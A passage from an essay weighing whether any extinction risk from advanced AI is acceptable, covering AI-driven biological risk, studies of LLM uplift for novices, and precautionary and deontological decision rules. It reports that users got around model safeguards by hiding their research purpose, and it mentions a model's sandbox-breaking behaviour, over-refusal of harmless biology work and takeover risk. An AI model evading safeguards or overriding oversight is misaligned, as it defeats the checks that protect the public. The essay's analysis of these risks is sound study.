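According to the essay, shutting down dangerous research everywhere would amount to taking control of the world, and until that happened, AI would make the biological danger worse. Developers can train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but people find ways around the refusals, and at least one competitor will probably have weaker safeguards. The essay treats these as minor problems. The main one is that AI speeds up science in general, and nobody can advance biology while withholding only the knowledge that would help people build a pathogen.

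Probably nobody in 2026 could make a pathogen that killed everyone, because the science does not exist. Without AI, humanity would probably learn how within the next hundred years. If AI compressed a century of progress into a decade, somebody could do it by 2036, even if every AI system refused to help with the weapon itself. Governments would also have had ten years to prepare instead of a hundred.

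Keeping this dangerous period short would require moving quickly from AI that accelerates biology to superintelligence that can control the danger, which leaves less time to make sure that superintelligence does what people want. The author concludes that biological risk from AI is lowest in the futures where the risk of an AI takeover is highest. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to build AI quickly as protection against pandemics.

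The argument has weak points. One commenter thinks a state with about $100 million could have made a world-ending pathogen decades ago but had no reason to. If so, AI would matter mainly because it gives terrorists and cults the same ability. How much risk that adds depends on how well people can defend themselves, though the author calls the balance between attack and defence irrelevant because an ability that was zero will become greater than zero.

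Defence may also get faster. One reply uses cybersecurity as a model: if defenders get a powerful AI system slightly before attackers do, they can repair the flaws it finds. Another comment agrees that defence should win in software but says nobody knows whether it would in biology, where the evidence is not encouraging. Vaccinating billions of people takes much longer than distributing a software patch, which takes hours.

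A further objection is that people can choose what AI speeds up. Developers could direct it towards monitoring and defence, and withhold some dangerous training. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, attributes that model's relative weakness on biological threats partly to a lack of relevant training. Forethought points out that when AI is advancing quickly, developing a protective tool even a few months earlier could mean it is ready before the danger it is meant to stop.

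AI could raise the yearly risk for a time and still lower the total. Suppose, as in the earlier made-up example, that the background hazard is 0.1% a year without AI, and that AI triples it for 15 years and then cuts it to 0.02%. After 20 years, the accumulated risk is about 4.5% with AI and 2% without it. The two are equal after about 53 years, and after a century the risk is 6% with AI and 9.5% without. But if the tripled hazard lasts longer than about 29 years, AI increases the risk over the whole century. These figures leave out the transition risk, which would count further against AI.

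### The evidence on biological uplift

Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much better people perform with AI than with ordinary tools such as internet search. Uplift appears to differ greatly between tasks done on a computer and tasks done in a laboratory.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave difficult biology problems to 57 people with little or no laboratory experience. Some could use large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, and others had only the internet. The novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate. They also beat experts on three of the four tests with an expert score, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI. The LLMs alone often did better than the novices using them. Nearly 90% of the participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite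 the models' safeguards.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, had 153 novices work in a laboratory for eight weeks without instruction. They randomly assigned 77 to use LLMs as well as the internet and 76 to use only the internet. The tasks modeled making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with LLMs (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) succeeded.

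The LLMs did seem to help with some of the work. Among people who had them, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they succeeded about six days earlier. They also got further in 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that LLMs made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both no benefit and more than a doubling.

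The two studies are consistent if knowing what to do is only part of laboratory work. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching. The LLMs also recommended wrong DNA sequences and materials, and novices could not recognise the errors.

Hong's trial is good evidence that chatbots in the summer of 2025 did not give ordinary novices the skills of a virologist. It can't rule out a moderate effect, because so few people in either group succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case, and the models they tested are now more than a year old.

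Evidence about newer models comes mostly from the companies that sell them. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) listed a human uplift trial for only one of seven developers, Anthropic. That trial had groups of eight to ten people write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon but did not test whether they could carry it out.

Anthropic uses two thresholds for AI help with making chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for new ones. In June 2026 it treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, though it said that the judgment was much less clear than for earlier models and that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It reached the same verdict on Claude Opus 5 in July. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, updated the threshold for new weapons, so verdicts from before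 and after its publication may not be strictly comparable.

CB-2 matters more for extinction risk, because an attacker would probably need something worse than any known disease to cause extinction. In an interview for 80,000 Hours, the biosecurity specialist Richard Moulange warned that "we can do worse than nature". He described AI-designed viruses that infect bacteria and outperformed the best natural ones in the laboratory. These viruses are no danger to people, but they show that AI can already improve on nature in one narrow area. Some leading biologists also worry that AI could lead to the creation of mirror organisms within ten years, sooner than they would otherwise expect.

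Skilled scientists raise a different concern from the novices in these studies. In September 2026 Anthropic reported five cases in which working scientists had hidden the purpose of their research to get around its safeguards. The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users* describes one who wanted to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and escape the immune system, apparently for a military research body. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reports that the company found about 35 potentially concerning research efforts in 30 days. Anthropic could not tell whether the scientists intended harm, so these findings are evidence of demand for help with risky research but only weak evidence of weapons programmes.

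Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine every year, yet biological attacks are extremely rare. The deadliest in modern American history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. Attacks may be rare because very few people with the skills want to kill indiscriminately, rather than because few people have the skills. That is less reassuring if AI gives the skills to groups like Aum Shinrikyo, which did want to.

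Safeguards reduce this danger but also hinder defenders, who need much of the same knowledge. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that in August Anthropic cut the biology requests it blocked by about 85%, because it was stopping too much harmless work, but still barred fields such as virology. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the public version of Anthropic's newest model still blocks most biology research tasks, while approved organisations can apply for a less restricted one. How often a model refuses can also change after release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) found that most models' refusals stayed steady over a month, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of harmless biology questions to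 57%.

### When lost protection is a real cost of abstaining

Anyone who argues that forgoing advanced AI means losing protection has to show that the protection would work. For example, treaty inspections protect nobody if no government allows them, and a vaccine design is useless if factories cannot produce the vaccine in time.

A protection counts as a benefit of advanced AI only if it requires advanced AI. People can track asteroids, store food, filter air and use narrow AI to screen DNA orders without building superintelligence.

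Finally, the protection has to arrive before the danger, and its value depends partly on where the danger comes from. Suppose a pathogen becomes possible in 2036 only because AI accelerated biology. A cure that AI produces in 2037 is too late, and even a cure in 2035 would only cancel a danger that AI had created. A society that abstained from advanced AI would need neither cure. But if humanity would learn to make the pathogen anyway, a few decades later, abstaining only postpones the need for a defence, and not having advanced AI by then could be a real disadvantage.

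Some invented fractions can illustrate how much these conditions matter. Suppose that half the risk from engineered pandemics would remain after every possible measure without advanced AI, that AI protection would have a 50% chance of working against that remainder, and that if it worked, it would have a 50% chance of arriving in time. Abstaining from advanced AI would then mean giving up protection against an eighth of the original risk. That is about 0.4 percentage points over the century using Ord's 3.3% risk of existential catastrophe, or about 0.001 points using the superforecasters' 0.01% risk of extinction by 2100. Any danger that AI adds before the protection is ready must be subtracted from both figures.

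## Whether a ban on any extinction risk can be obeyed

The third and fourth steps of the objection were that every available option carries some extinction risk, and that a rule forbidding every option cannot guide a choice. Whether these steps defeat the zero-risk rule depends on what its supporters mean by "No extinction risk is acceptable." The phrase could mean at least five different rules, and only some of them forbid every option.

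### Five rules and one example

- **Safe-option rule:** choose only an option that leaves humanity with no extinction risk.
- **No-imposing rule:** never create a risk of extinction yourself.
- **Lowest-total rule:** choose the option with the lowest total probability of extinction.
- **Avoidable-risk rule:** do not impose an extinction risk that a feasible alternative would avoid.
- **Threshold rule:** accept extinction risk only below a fixed level.

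The made-up numbers used earlier are enough to show how the rules differ. The background hazard was 0.1% a year, and superintelligence halved it. The transition risk was 10% if the transition happened now, or 2% after twenty years of safety research. The table gives each option's total risk over a century and whether each rule permits it.

| Rule | Build now (14.4%) | Wait, then build (7.7%) | Abstain (9.5%) |
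|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-option | No | No | No |
| No-imposing | No | No | Yes |
| Lowest-total | No | Yes | No |
| Avoidable-risk | No | Only if abstaining is not feasible | Yes |
| Threshold, at 10% of total risk | No | Yes | Yes |

The objection defeats the safe-option rule. Supporters of that rule could instead aim to get the total risk as close to zero as possible, but that is the lowest-total rule, which in this example would have humanity build superintelligence after twenty years. The objection doesn't apply to the lowest-total rule because that rule already compares totals.

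People can obey a rule against imposing any extinction risk by not developing advanced AI, even though a 9.5% background risk remains. But doing so makes sense only for someone who thinks creating a danger is morally worse than leaving one in place.

A company can abstain by doing nothing, but campaigners who want a worldwide ban have to act, and their actions may carry risks too. In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred propose letting AI put people out of work quickly and using the resulting anger to win an international ban. They admit that mass unemployment could raise tensions between countries, which could make nuclear war or an engineered pandemic more likely. A rule against creating any extinction risk would therefore forbid pursuing a ban this way.

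Taken literally, a rule against imposing any extinction risk may forbid much of what governments do. A nuclear-armed state might start a war by accident if it keeps its weapons, or tempt a rival to attack if it gives them up. To be usable, the rule probably has to ignore risks below some minimum probability, which makes it a threshold rule for imposed risks.

The political philosopher Simon Caney defends something like the avoidable-risk rule for climate change. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, he argues that governments must choose a policy that would not violate human rights over one that plausibly might, however unlikely the violation is.

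Under this rule, whether building AI is wrong depends on the alternatives. If humanity can abstain, building is wrong both now and later, because abstaining avoids the whole transition risk. If humanity can only delay, building now is still wrong, because waiting avoids eight of the ten percentage points of that risk. A single company may find that abstaining avoids very little risk, since its rivals would build anyway, but each rival can make the same argument.

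The rule is also unclear about alternatives that are themselves dangerous. Abstaining avoids the transition risk but leaves total risk 1.8 points higher than waiting and then building. Caney's version requires an alternative with no plausible rights violation, and a world still exposed to nuclear war hardly meets that condition.

A threshold on total risk may be impossible to meet. A 5% threshold would forbid all three options in the example. A 1% threshold would rule out abstaining if the background extinction risk were near Ord's 9% a century for existential catastrophe, but would allow it if the superforecasters' estimates were right. A threshold on *imposed* risk avoids this problem because a company can always meet it by not building.

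American food law has a precedent for such thresholds. Sunstein (2003) notes in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that the Food and Drug Administration interpreted a ban on cancer-causing additives as covering only those that posed more than a one-in-a-million risk to people.

### Sunstein's charge of paralysis

Long before AI, environmental lawyers and philosophers had a version of this dispute over the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against a possible harm without waiting for proof. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty was no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. In 1998, a group of scientists, officials and activists went further in the Wingspread Declaration, which put the burden of proof on whoever wanted to carry out the risky activity.

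Sunstein, a legal scholar, accepts weaker versions of the precautionary principle and says that a one-in-100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths deserves extremely serious attention. He objects to a strong version that requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and regulation is expensive. He argues that this version "leads in no direction at all", because regulation creates possible risks too.

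His examples are risk-risk tradeoffs like the ones Graham and Wiener collected. Long testing protects patients from dangerous drugs but delays drugs that would have saved some patients. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal. A town that must pay to remove arsenic from its water may close its water system, leaving residents to dig wells that contain more arsenic. Ground-level ozone appears to damage health but may also reduce skin cancer and cataracts, so the strong principle would require governments both to regulate it strictly and to leave it alone.

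Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems usable only because people overlook some of the risks. They mind a loss more than a missed gain, focus on dangers that come easily to mind, and tend to believe that nature is benign. The same biases could explain the appeal of the zero-risk rule, since an AI catastrophe is a vivid loss while a pandemic that AI would have prevented is a missed gain, but this doesn't show that supporters of a ban are mistaken. A person who has looked at the evidence that natural extinction risk is below 0.1% a century isn't simply assuming that nature is benign.

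One reply to Sunstein is that he attacks a version of the precautionary principle that few people hold. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Alan Randall with the point that the paralysis argument assumes both that any risk triggers the principle and that the risks of acting and not acting are roughly equal. Most versions of the principle apply only to severe harms, and in past cases such as asbestos the two risks were far from equal. This reply works less well for AI, because extinction is as severe as a harm can be, it could follow from either acting or not acting, and people disagree about whether the two risks are roughly equal.

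### Thresholds, consistency and worst cases

A natural fix is to apply precaution only to threats that are plausible enough. This excludes fantasies but need not set a minimum probability. David Resnik, whose version the encyclopedia describes, requires scientific reasons to think a threat is possible, and he accepts that a plausible threat may be very improbable.

Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* explains why a threshold isn't enough. If the precaution's own dangers also pass the threshold, the principle still recommends both for and against the precaution. Suppose the limit in the made-up example is a 3% chance of causing extinction. Building now exceeds it, with a transition risk of 10%. A century-long ban also exceeds it, because a working superintelligence would have lowered the century's background risk from 9.5% to 4.9%, and only that 4.6-point difference counts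 against the ban.

Steel's solution requires consistency and efficiency. He treats every precautionary rule as specifying how bad the harm must be, how good the evidence must be and what precaution should follow. People can adjust these three parts to the case, but consistency requires that the finished rule not also recommend against its own precaution. If several precautions meet this requirement, efficiency requires people to choose the cheapest.

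Under the same 3% limit, a twenty-year pause is consistent, although the century-long ban is not. The pause gives up only about one percentage point of protection, and building afterwards carries a 2% risk. If the background hazard were ten times smaller, the century-long ban would give up only about half a percentage point and would also be consistent. Precaution can therefore give a definite answer without forbidding everything, but the answer depends on the size of the background risk and how much of it AI would remove.

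Consistency also applies to how a government enforces a ban. Steel cites the 2003 invasion of Iraq as something the principle might be unable to justify. If a government risked nuclear war by attacking another country's data centres to stop AI, the rule that prohibited the AI might also prohibit the attack.

Steel rejects a simpler solution, Per Sandin's view that a precaution is always relative to one danger. On this view, a doctor who prescribes antibiotics before surgery is taking a precaution against infection, and the spread of resistant bacteria is a separate matter. Steel sees no reason to leave a plausible harm out of the decision. By the same reasoning, a supporter of an AI ban can't ignore the risk of pandemics just because the debate is about AI.

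In a review of *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Manson objects that Steel never says what makes a harm a catastrophe. Steel counts climate change as one because many millions of people could suffer severely, but does not count a carbon tax that costs the world 1% to 3.5% of its output by 2050. Manson sees no clear basis for comparing a health catastrophe with an economic one. Extinction is much easier to define. But if a rule covered anything that harmed millions, people who died because they lacked AI-designed medicines would count against a ban, and consistency would be harder to achieve.

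The philosopher Stephen Gardiner starts instead from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Used everywhere, maximin is too cautious. Between an option worth either 7 or 6 and another worth either 15 or 5, it selects the first, even if the chance of getting 5 is one in a hundred. Following John Rawls, Gardiner would use it only when four conditions hold:

1. People have no reliable way to estimate the probabilities.
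2. They care little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The dangers are realistic.

The AI debate arguably meets the first condition, given how far apart the estimates are. But abstaining doesn't provide the guaranteed minimum if a nuclear war or an engineered pathogen could realistically end humanity in the meantime. The worst outcome is then extinction whether humanity builds or abstains, so maximin gives no reason to prefer either.

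Minimax regret, another rule for decisions without probabilities, doesn't favor either building AI or abstaining. It selects the option whose worst-case shortfall from the best choice in hindsight is smallest. That shortfall is the same for both options, because each could lead to an extinction that the other would have prevented. This would happen with building if AI turned out to be deadly, and with abstaining if a pathogen killed everyone when safe AI would have stopped it.

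Gardiner's rule can favor abstaining if extinction from other causes is too far-fetched to count. Even then, the rule applies only if people care little about what superintelligence might offer beyond survival, and many care a great deal. Steel also thinks the rule's four conditions make a decision so easy that most other rules would give the same answer as maximin, which leaves the hard cases unsolved. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that Gardiner's rule does not even match people's judgments about the standard environmental cases.

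### One decision or the whole series

Another problem with the threshold rule is that someone has to decide what it applies to. An exchange in the journal *Philosophy of AI* about the paper "AI Survival Stories" addressed this problem. The paper, by Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, describes several ways humanity might survive AI, including a lasting ban on dangerous research.

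Vredenburgh, replying to them, doubts that the precautionary principle would support such a ban. On her rough definition, the principle rules out policies with a suitable likelihood of very serious harm. Drawing on work by Johanna Thoma, she argues that the result depends on how many choices are considered together. Each new AI system adds very little risk and may bring large benefits, so the principle would probably support building it. Applied to the whole series, it would probably support caution. She sees no neutral way to choose between these results and expects politicians to take a short-term view.

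Suppose the limit is 1% and developers release twenty systems, each with a 0.5% chance of causing extinction. Each release is within the limit, but the total risk is 9.5%. Vredenburgh adds that the threshold is probably vague, so even people who know they are close to it can tell themselves that one more system makes no difference.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept this as a description of politics and add that if Europe alone banned AI development, the United States and China would carry on, so the total danger would hardly change. But they think an ideal decision-maker could avoid Vredenburgh's trap. Each year of development makes later development more likely, because society comes to depend on AI, and an ideal decision-maker would count that effect as part of this year's risk. They also argue that a risk that rises every year must at some point cross the threshold, even if nobody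 can say exactly when.

The first point is better because following it means judging a decision together with what it will lead to. The second doesn't help someone who can't tell when they have reached the threshold. A government could deal with this by setting a limit on the total in advance, low enough that stopping a little late would still be safe.

Abstaining raises the same question of scope. If the background extinction risk is 0.1% a year, each year of waiting stays within a 1% limit, but a century of waiting exceeds it. Anyone who adds up the risks of successive AI systems also has to add up the risk from each year of abstaining.

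### The argument from repeated gambles

*On extinction risk over time and AI* defends the zero-risk rule on the grounds that even risks that sound tolerable accumulate. If humanity took 100 independent gambles, each with a 1% risk of extinction, its chance of surviving them all would be 0.99^100, or about 37%.

The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't follow that the first gamble must be forbidden, because people could limit the total risk instead. If they accepted a 1% risk once and then required each later risk to be at most half the one before, the total would stay below 2% however many gambles they took.

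By the essay's reasoning, people would probably keep making exceptions to such a limit, but later generations could also break a limit of zero. The advantage of a zero limit is that violations are easier to see, whereas people can dispute estimates of a 1% risk.

Background risk accumulates in the same way. If humanity never builds superintelligence and faces a constant background risk of 1% a century, its chance of surviving 100 centuries is the same 37%. At 0.1% a century, the chance is about 90%. Anyone alarmed by the repeated gambles therefore has a reason to want the background risk removed too.

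A single gamble might even be worth taking if it ended the later ones. The table compares some paths over 100 centuries, starting from a background risk of 1% a century. The numbers are again illustrative.

| Path | Chance of surviving 100 centuries |
|---|---|
| Abstain throughout | 37% |
| One 10% gamble that removes all later risk | 90% |
| One 10% gamble that halves later risk | 55% |
| One 10% gamble that leaves later risk unchanged | 33% |
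| Ten 10% gambles in quick succession, after which all risk ends | 35% |

If success removed all later risk, the single gamble would beat abstaining at any transition risk below about 63%. This result depends entirely on the assumption of permanent safety. More powerful successors might well follow the first superintelligence, each with its own chance of going wrong, and the path would then look more like the last row of the table.

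Comparing building superintelligence now with never building it also omits the option of waiting until it can be built more safely. In this example, waiting a century lowers humanity's chance of survival by about 1%. If safety research during that century cut the transition risk from 10% to 5%, waiting would be worth it, even though a successful transition would make humanity permanently safe.

The essay objects only to *increasing* extinction risk, so its argument doesn't rule out a gamble that removes more risk than it adds. It does rule out a long series of gambles that each add to the total, which may be a fair description of a race between AI companies.

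### Maxipok and the lowest total

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) presents maxipok, a well-known relative of the lowest-total rule, as a guide to action. The rule, as quoted in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, is that people pursuing the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

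Maximising the probability of avoiding a catastrophe is the same as minimising its total probability. Maxipok therefore differs from the lowest-total rule mainly in covering every existential catastrophe, not only extinction. It makes no distinction between deaths from AI and deaths from a pandemic, or between risks people create and risks they leave in place. If the percentages in the first example covered all existential catastrophes, maxipok would select waiting and then building, or abstaining if waiting were impossible.

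Maxipok always allows at least one option when someone is choosing among a few, because at least one has the highest chance of an OK outcome. But it can be very demanding. If humanity followed it strictly, it would have to give up an enormous benefit to lower the total risk from 7.71% to 7.70%. A person who says that no extinction risk is acceptable might welcome that, but the rule would also require building superintelligence if doing so lowered the total risk by 0.01 percentage points.

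*Against Maxipok* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) objects that the Maxipok rule depends on futures falling into two sharply separate groups, so that avoiding catastrophe is almost all that matters. Forethought's newsletter version gives a counterexample in which governments could form a strong world government that would cut extinction risk from 1% to zero, but would also lock in authoritarian control and make all future civilization 5% less valuable. If a future without that loss is worth 1, the present system has an expected value of 0.99 and the world government 0.95, so minimising extinction risk would mean choosing the worse option.

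A comment on *Against Maxipok* replies that this treats a heuristic as if it had to be right every time, and quotes Bostrom's description of maxipok as at best "a rule of thumb". That is a fair defence, but it also means the rule alone can't settle the argument about AI. Superintelligence might end the repeated gambles in a way close to the counterexample, by controlling dangerous research everywhere. People would then need to ask how much freedom they had lost as well as how much safer they had become.

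## Natural hazards and risks that people impose

Suppose an asteroid and a laboratory experiment each have a 1% chance of killing everyone this year. The same people would die either way. If a government could remove only one of these risks, and removing either cost the same, it would have no obvious reason to remove the one from the experiment.

Whether the laboratory may run the experiment is a separate question. Someone can think the two extinctions would be equally bad and still agree with supporters of the no-imposing rule that nobody has the right to risk causing one. They usually cite the difference between doing and allowing harm, consent, blame, profit, or nature's long track record. Comparing pairs of cases with equal probabilities helps show how much each of these matters.

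### Creating a risk and failing to remove one

Suppose an astronomer could deflect the asteroid only by giving up her research grant, and a physicist could cancel the experiment only by giving up his. If both keep their grants, the physicist has created a 1% risk of human extinction and the astronomer has only allowed one, but most people would condemn both. A 1% risk to eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and when preventing them requires giving up only a grant, the difference between creating a risk and allowing one hardly matters.

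The difference between causing a harm and failing to prevent one matters more when avoiding one harm means accepting another. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, discuss a case from the philosopher Philippa Foot. A driver is hurrying to save five people from the tide and can reach them only by running over someone on a narrow path. Most people think the driver must stop, even though five people will die instead of one. If they are right, a death the driver causes counts for more than five times as much as a death the driver prevents.

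A much smaller factor would change the result in the earlier made-up example. There, abstaining from AI carried a 9.5% risk of extinction over the century, and waiting twenty years before building it carried 7.7%, with about two points from the transition and the rest from background risk. If a risk that people create counts more than about 1.9 times as much as one they leave in place, abstaining is the better choice, although it is more likely to end in extinction.

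But the person on the path dies so that others can live, whereas in the AI example everyone's chance of survival goes up. MacAskill and Mogensen doubt that this is enough to justify causing harm. They borrow a case from Frances Kamm about an ambulance programmed not to brake for a pedestrian if stopping would cost more lives on board. The ambulance might lower everybody's risk of death, yet they think a town that accepts the usual rules against harming people is not permitted to use it. Many people will agree, but the ambulance still sacrifices a pedestrian for its passengers, whereas if superintelligence killed everyone, no survivors would owe their lives to the victims. The right factor for AI is therefore probably lower than the one for the narrow path, though it could easily still be above 1.9.

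### Consent, blame and profit

Two patients have operations with the same benefits and the same 2% risk of death. One agreed to the operation, but the surgeon never asked the other, although she was awake and able to answer. She has a serious complaint even if she recovers. Bostrom compared humanity's choice about superintelligence to a heart patient's choice about surgery, but the heart patient decides whether to take the risk, while many people exposed to the risks of superintelligence may not get to decide.

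Eight billion people can't all agree to a risk, and children and future generations can't consent at all, so some authority has to decide for them. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, describes a case without such an authority. Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, reportedly said he would have stopped the bomb tests if the chance of a global catastrophe had been above three in a million. Hans Bethe, who also worked on the bomb, thought that Compton had made up the figure and that it was far too high. Even if Bethe was right, Compton was describing a limit that a few scientists had set for the whole world.

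*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) asks whether a democratic majority anywhere wants "god-like" AI. Even if a majority in one country did, it could not consent for everybody else. A ban needs authority too, since it leaves people exposed to pandemics and nuclear war, and some of them might prefer to gamble on AI. The need for consent is therefore a good argument for a fair way of deciding, but it doesn't settle whether to ban such AI.

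Imposed risks also differ from natural ones because someone can be blamed for them. Suppose a village faces a 1% chance of a landslide, either because the hillside is naturally unstable or because a mining company has dug into it. The villagers can demand that the company explain itself, pay for safety work or stop digging, but if the instability is natural, they have no one to make such demands of. After an extinction nobody would be left to blame anyone, so holding people responsible is useful only beforehand.

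Part of the difference is practical, because closing a mine may be easier than securing a mountain. Lazar and colleagues similarly suggest that people may have more control over the future of AI than over pandemics or nuclear war. If securing the mountain were no harder than closing the mine, this practical reason would disappear, but the company would still owe the villagers more than a stranger would.

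A company can't avoid responsibility just by pointing to its competitors. MacAskill and Mogensen think an arms trader should refuse to sell weapons to a brutal dictator even if the dictator will buy the same weapons elsewhere. An AI company that says its rivals would build superintelligence anyway is in a similar position, unless it can show that its own involvement makes the outcome safer.

If two laboratories run experiments with the same 1% risk, and one sells its results while the other gives them away, the charitable laboratory has no better right to endanger the world. Profit still matters, partly because the owners keep the gains while everyone shares the danger, and partly because it makes the company's estimate of 1% harder to believe. Lazar and colleagues are wary of people who want to profit from AI and also be trusted to protect humanity from it. Money isn't the only source of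 bias. Particle colliders are mostly public projects, and Kent still wants experts with no stake in them to take part in debates about their safety.

Humanity's long survival suggests that natural extinction risk is below about 0.1% a century, so a real 1% risk from a laboratory would be at least ten times the total natural risk over a hundred years. But if an asteroid and an experiment each have a 1% chance of killing everyone, they are equally dangerous. The survival record affects only how far we can trust the estimates. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's orbit, while expert guesses about superintelligence may be wrong by a factor of a hundred. That uncertainty is a good reason to wait if more research would improve the guesses.

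### Dangers that other people create

The risk of nuclear war comes from people other than AI developers. In Ord's estimates, the same is true of nearly all background risk, so almost none of the risk that AI might reduce is natural.

The implications depend on why imposing risks is wrong. One principle is that nobody should endanger humanity. An AI company must then not deploy a system that does so, even if the system would prevent a nuclear war that is more likely than the catastrophe it might cause, just as Foot's driver must stop for the person on the path. Another principle is that everyone should try to minimise the risks that anybody imposes on others. This treats nuclear weapons and AI alike and excludes only natural hazards, so with Ord's figures it would nearly always lead to the same choice as minimising total risk.

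The principle against endangering humanity oneself fits better with how people usually think about stopping wrongdoers. A passer-by may try to stop an armed robber but may not drive through a crowd to do it. Police have more freedom because the public has given them the job, whereas no electorate has given AI companies the job of preventing nuclear war. Even police call off chases that become too dangerous.

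More than one person can be responsible for some dangers. If a terrorist used an AI system to design a pathogen and killed people with it, the terrorist would be the murderer, but the developer would share some responsibility, as an arms dealer does when a buyer uses the weapons to kill.

### Whether a ban blocks a rescue

A company that decides not to build superintelligence merely allows any deaths that superintelligence would have prevented, but a government that bans it also stops everyone else from building it. Holding back a lifeguard while a child drowns is much closer to killing than failing to swim out to the child oneself. If a pathogen wiped out humanity and superintelligence would have stopped it, supporters of the ban could not say that they had only allowed the deaths.

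However, if the lifeguard's rescue boat has a 10% chance of exploding and killing everyone on the beach, the person who holds it back is protecting the crowd. In the AI case, nobody is drowning yet, and the AI that would serve as the rescue boat does not exist.

Drug regulation may be a closer comparison. When a regulator holds back an untested drug, some patients die who would have lived, but few people say the regulator killed them. They would be more likely to say so if trials had already shown the drug to be safe and effective. Banning a superintelligence that everyone knew to be safe would likewise amount to blocking a rescue, but banning one that might kill everyone is more like refusing to let a company test its drug on the whole population.

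A ban blocks less protection if it exempts narrow protective tools, and more if it stays in force after researchers have solved the safety problems. If blocking protection were as bad as creating danger, both sides would be doing harm, and the choice would again depend mainly on which risk was larger.

### The Paralysis Argument

MacAskill and Mogensen think the usual distinction between doing and allowing harm has an absurd consequence. Someone who drives to the supermarket slightly delays other drivers. A few of those drivers may conceive a child that day, and a delay of milliseconds can change which sperm fertilises the egg, and so who is born. That person will have accidents and children, and will change who else is born. A single trip has a significant chance of altering a conception. If it does, the effects spread for as long as humanity lasts, eventually causing many deaths and preventing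 perhaps as many.

The deaths and rescues don't cancel out for someone who thinks that harming people is worse than allowing harm, and that the reasons against harming people are stronger than the reasons for giving them equally large benefits. MacAskill and Mogensen compare the trip to rolling magic dice that pay a dollar and will either kill someone or save someone, with roughly equal chances. A person with these two beliefs should refuse to roll. People would also die if that person stayed at home, but the person would only be allowing those deaths. The two beliefs therefore seem to require everyone to do as little as possible.

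MacAskill and Mogensen object to the reply that nobody is responsible for effects they can't foresee, because it would require some probability below which people may ignore a harm. Someone who ignored a tiny chance that pressing a button would kill one person would then have to ignore the same chance that it would kill a million. This is also a good reason not to dismiss a risk of extinction just because it is small.

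Their preferred solution is to devote one's life to improving the very long-term future, for example by reducing extinction risk, so that the intended good is as large as the unforeseeable harms. This would make morality extremely demanding. It would also bring opponents of imposed risk much closer to comparing total risks, because they would have to ask which choice gives humanity the best long-term prospects.

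Deontology is the view that some acts are wrong even when they would have better results. *The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021), a blog post, reports one defence of it, suggested by David O'Brien, in which the strict rules cover only harms that people intend or use as a means. Shoppers don't intend the distant car crashes their shopping might lead to, so they can go on shopping. But AI developers don't intend extinction either. On this view, building superintelligence would still be wrong if the foreseeable harm outweighed the expected benefits, but opponents would have to show that it did.

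*Deontology the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism*, an online essay, points out that the Paralysis Argument would also make it wrong to have children, which few deontologists believe. Most lives may contain so much more good than harm that even a strong bias against causing harm would allow people to create them. The essay also rejects the proposed escape from the argument, because preventing extinction leads to a vast number of future lives and therefore of harms. If that is right, the Paralysis Argument would forbid both building protective AI and campaigning against dangerous AI, so it could not help anyone choose between them.

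A comment on the essay suggests, more usefully for the AI debate, that people are responsible for an event only if they made that kind of event more likely. A trip to the supermarket changes which fatal crashes happen in future without making them more common, whereas building superintelligence would make extinction by AI more likely. This test gives the right result in both cases, but it has trouble with the magic dice, since rolling them hardly changes the expected number of deaths and most people would still refuse. *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (Unruh, 2023) also defends the rule against doing harm. The dispute continues, but an engineer who thinks a system has a 10% chance of killing everyone is in a very different position from someone driving to the supermarket.

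### Natural events as evidence and as a limit

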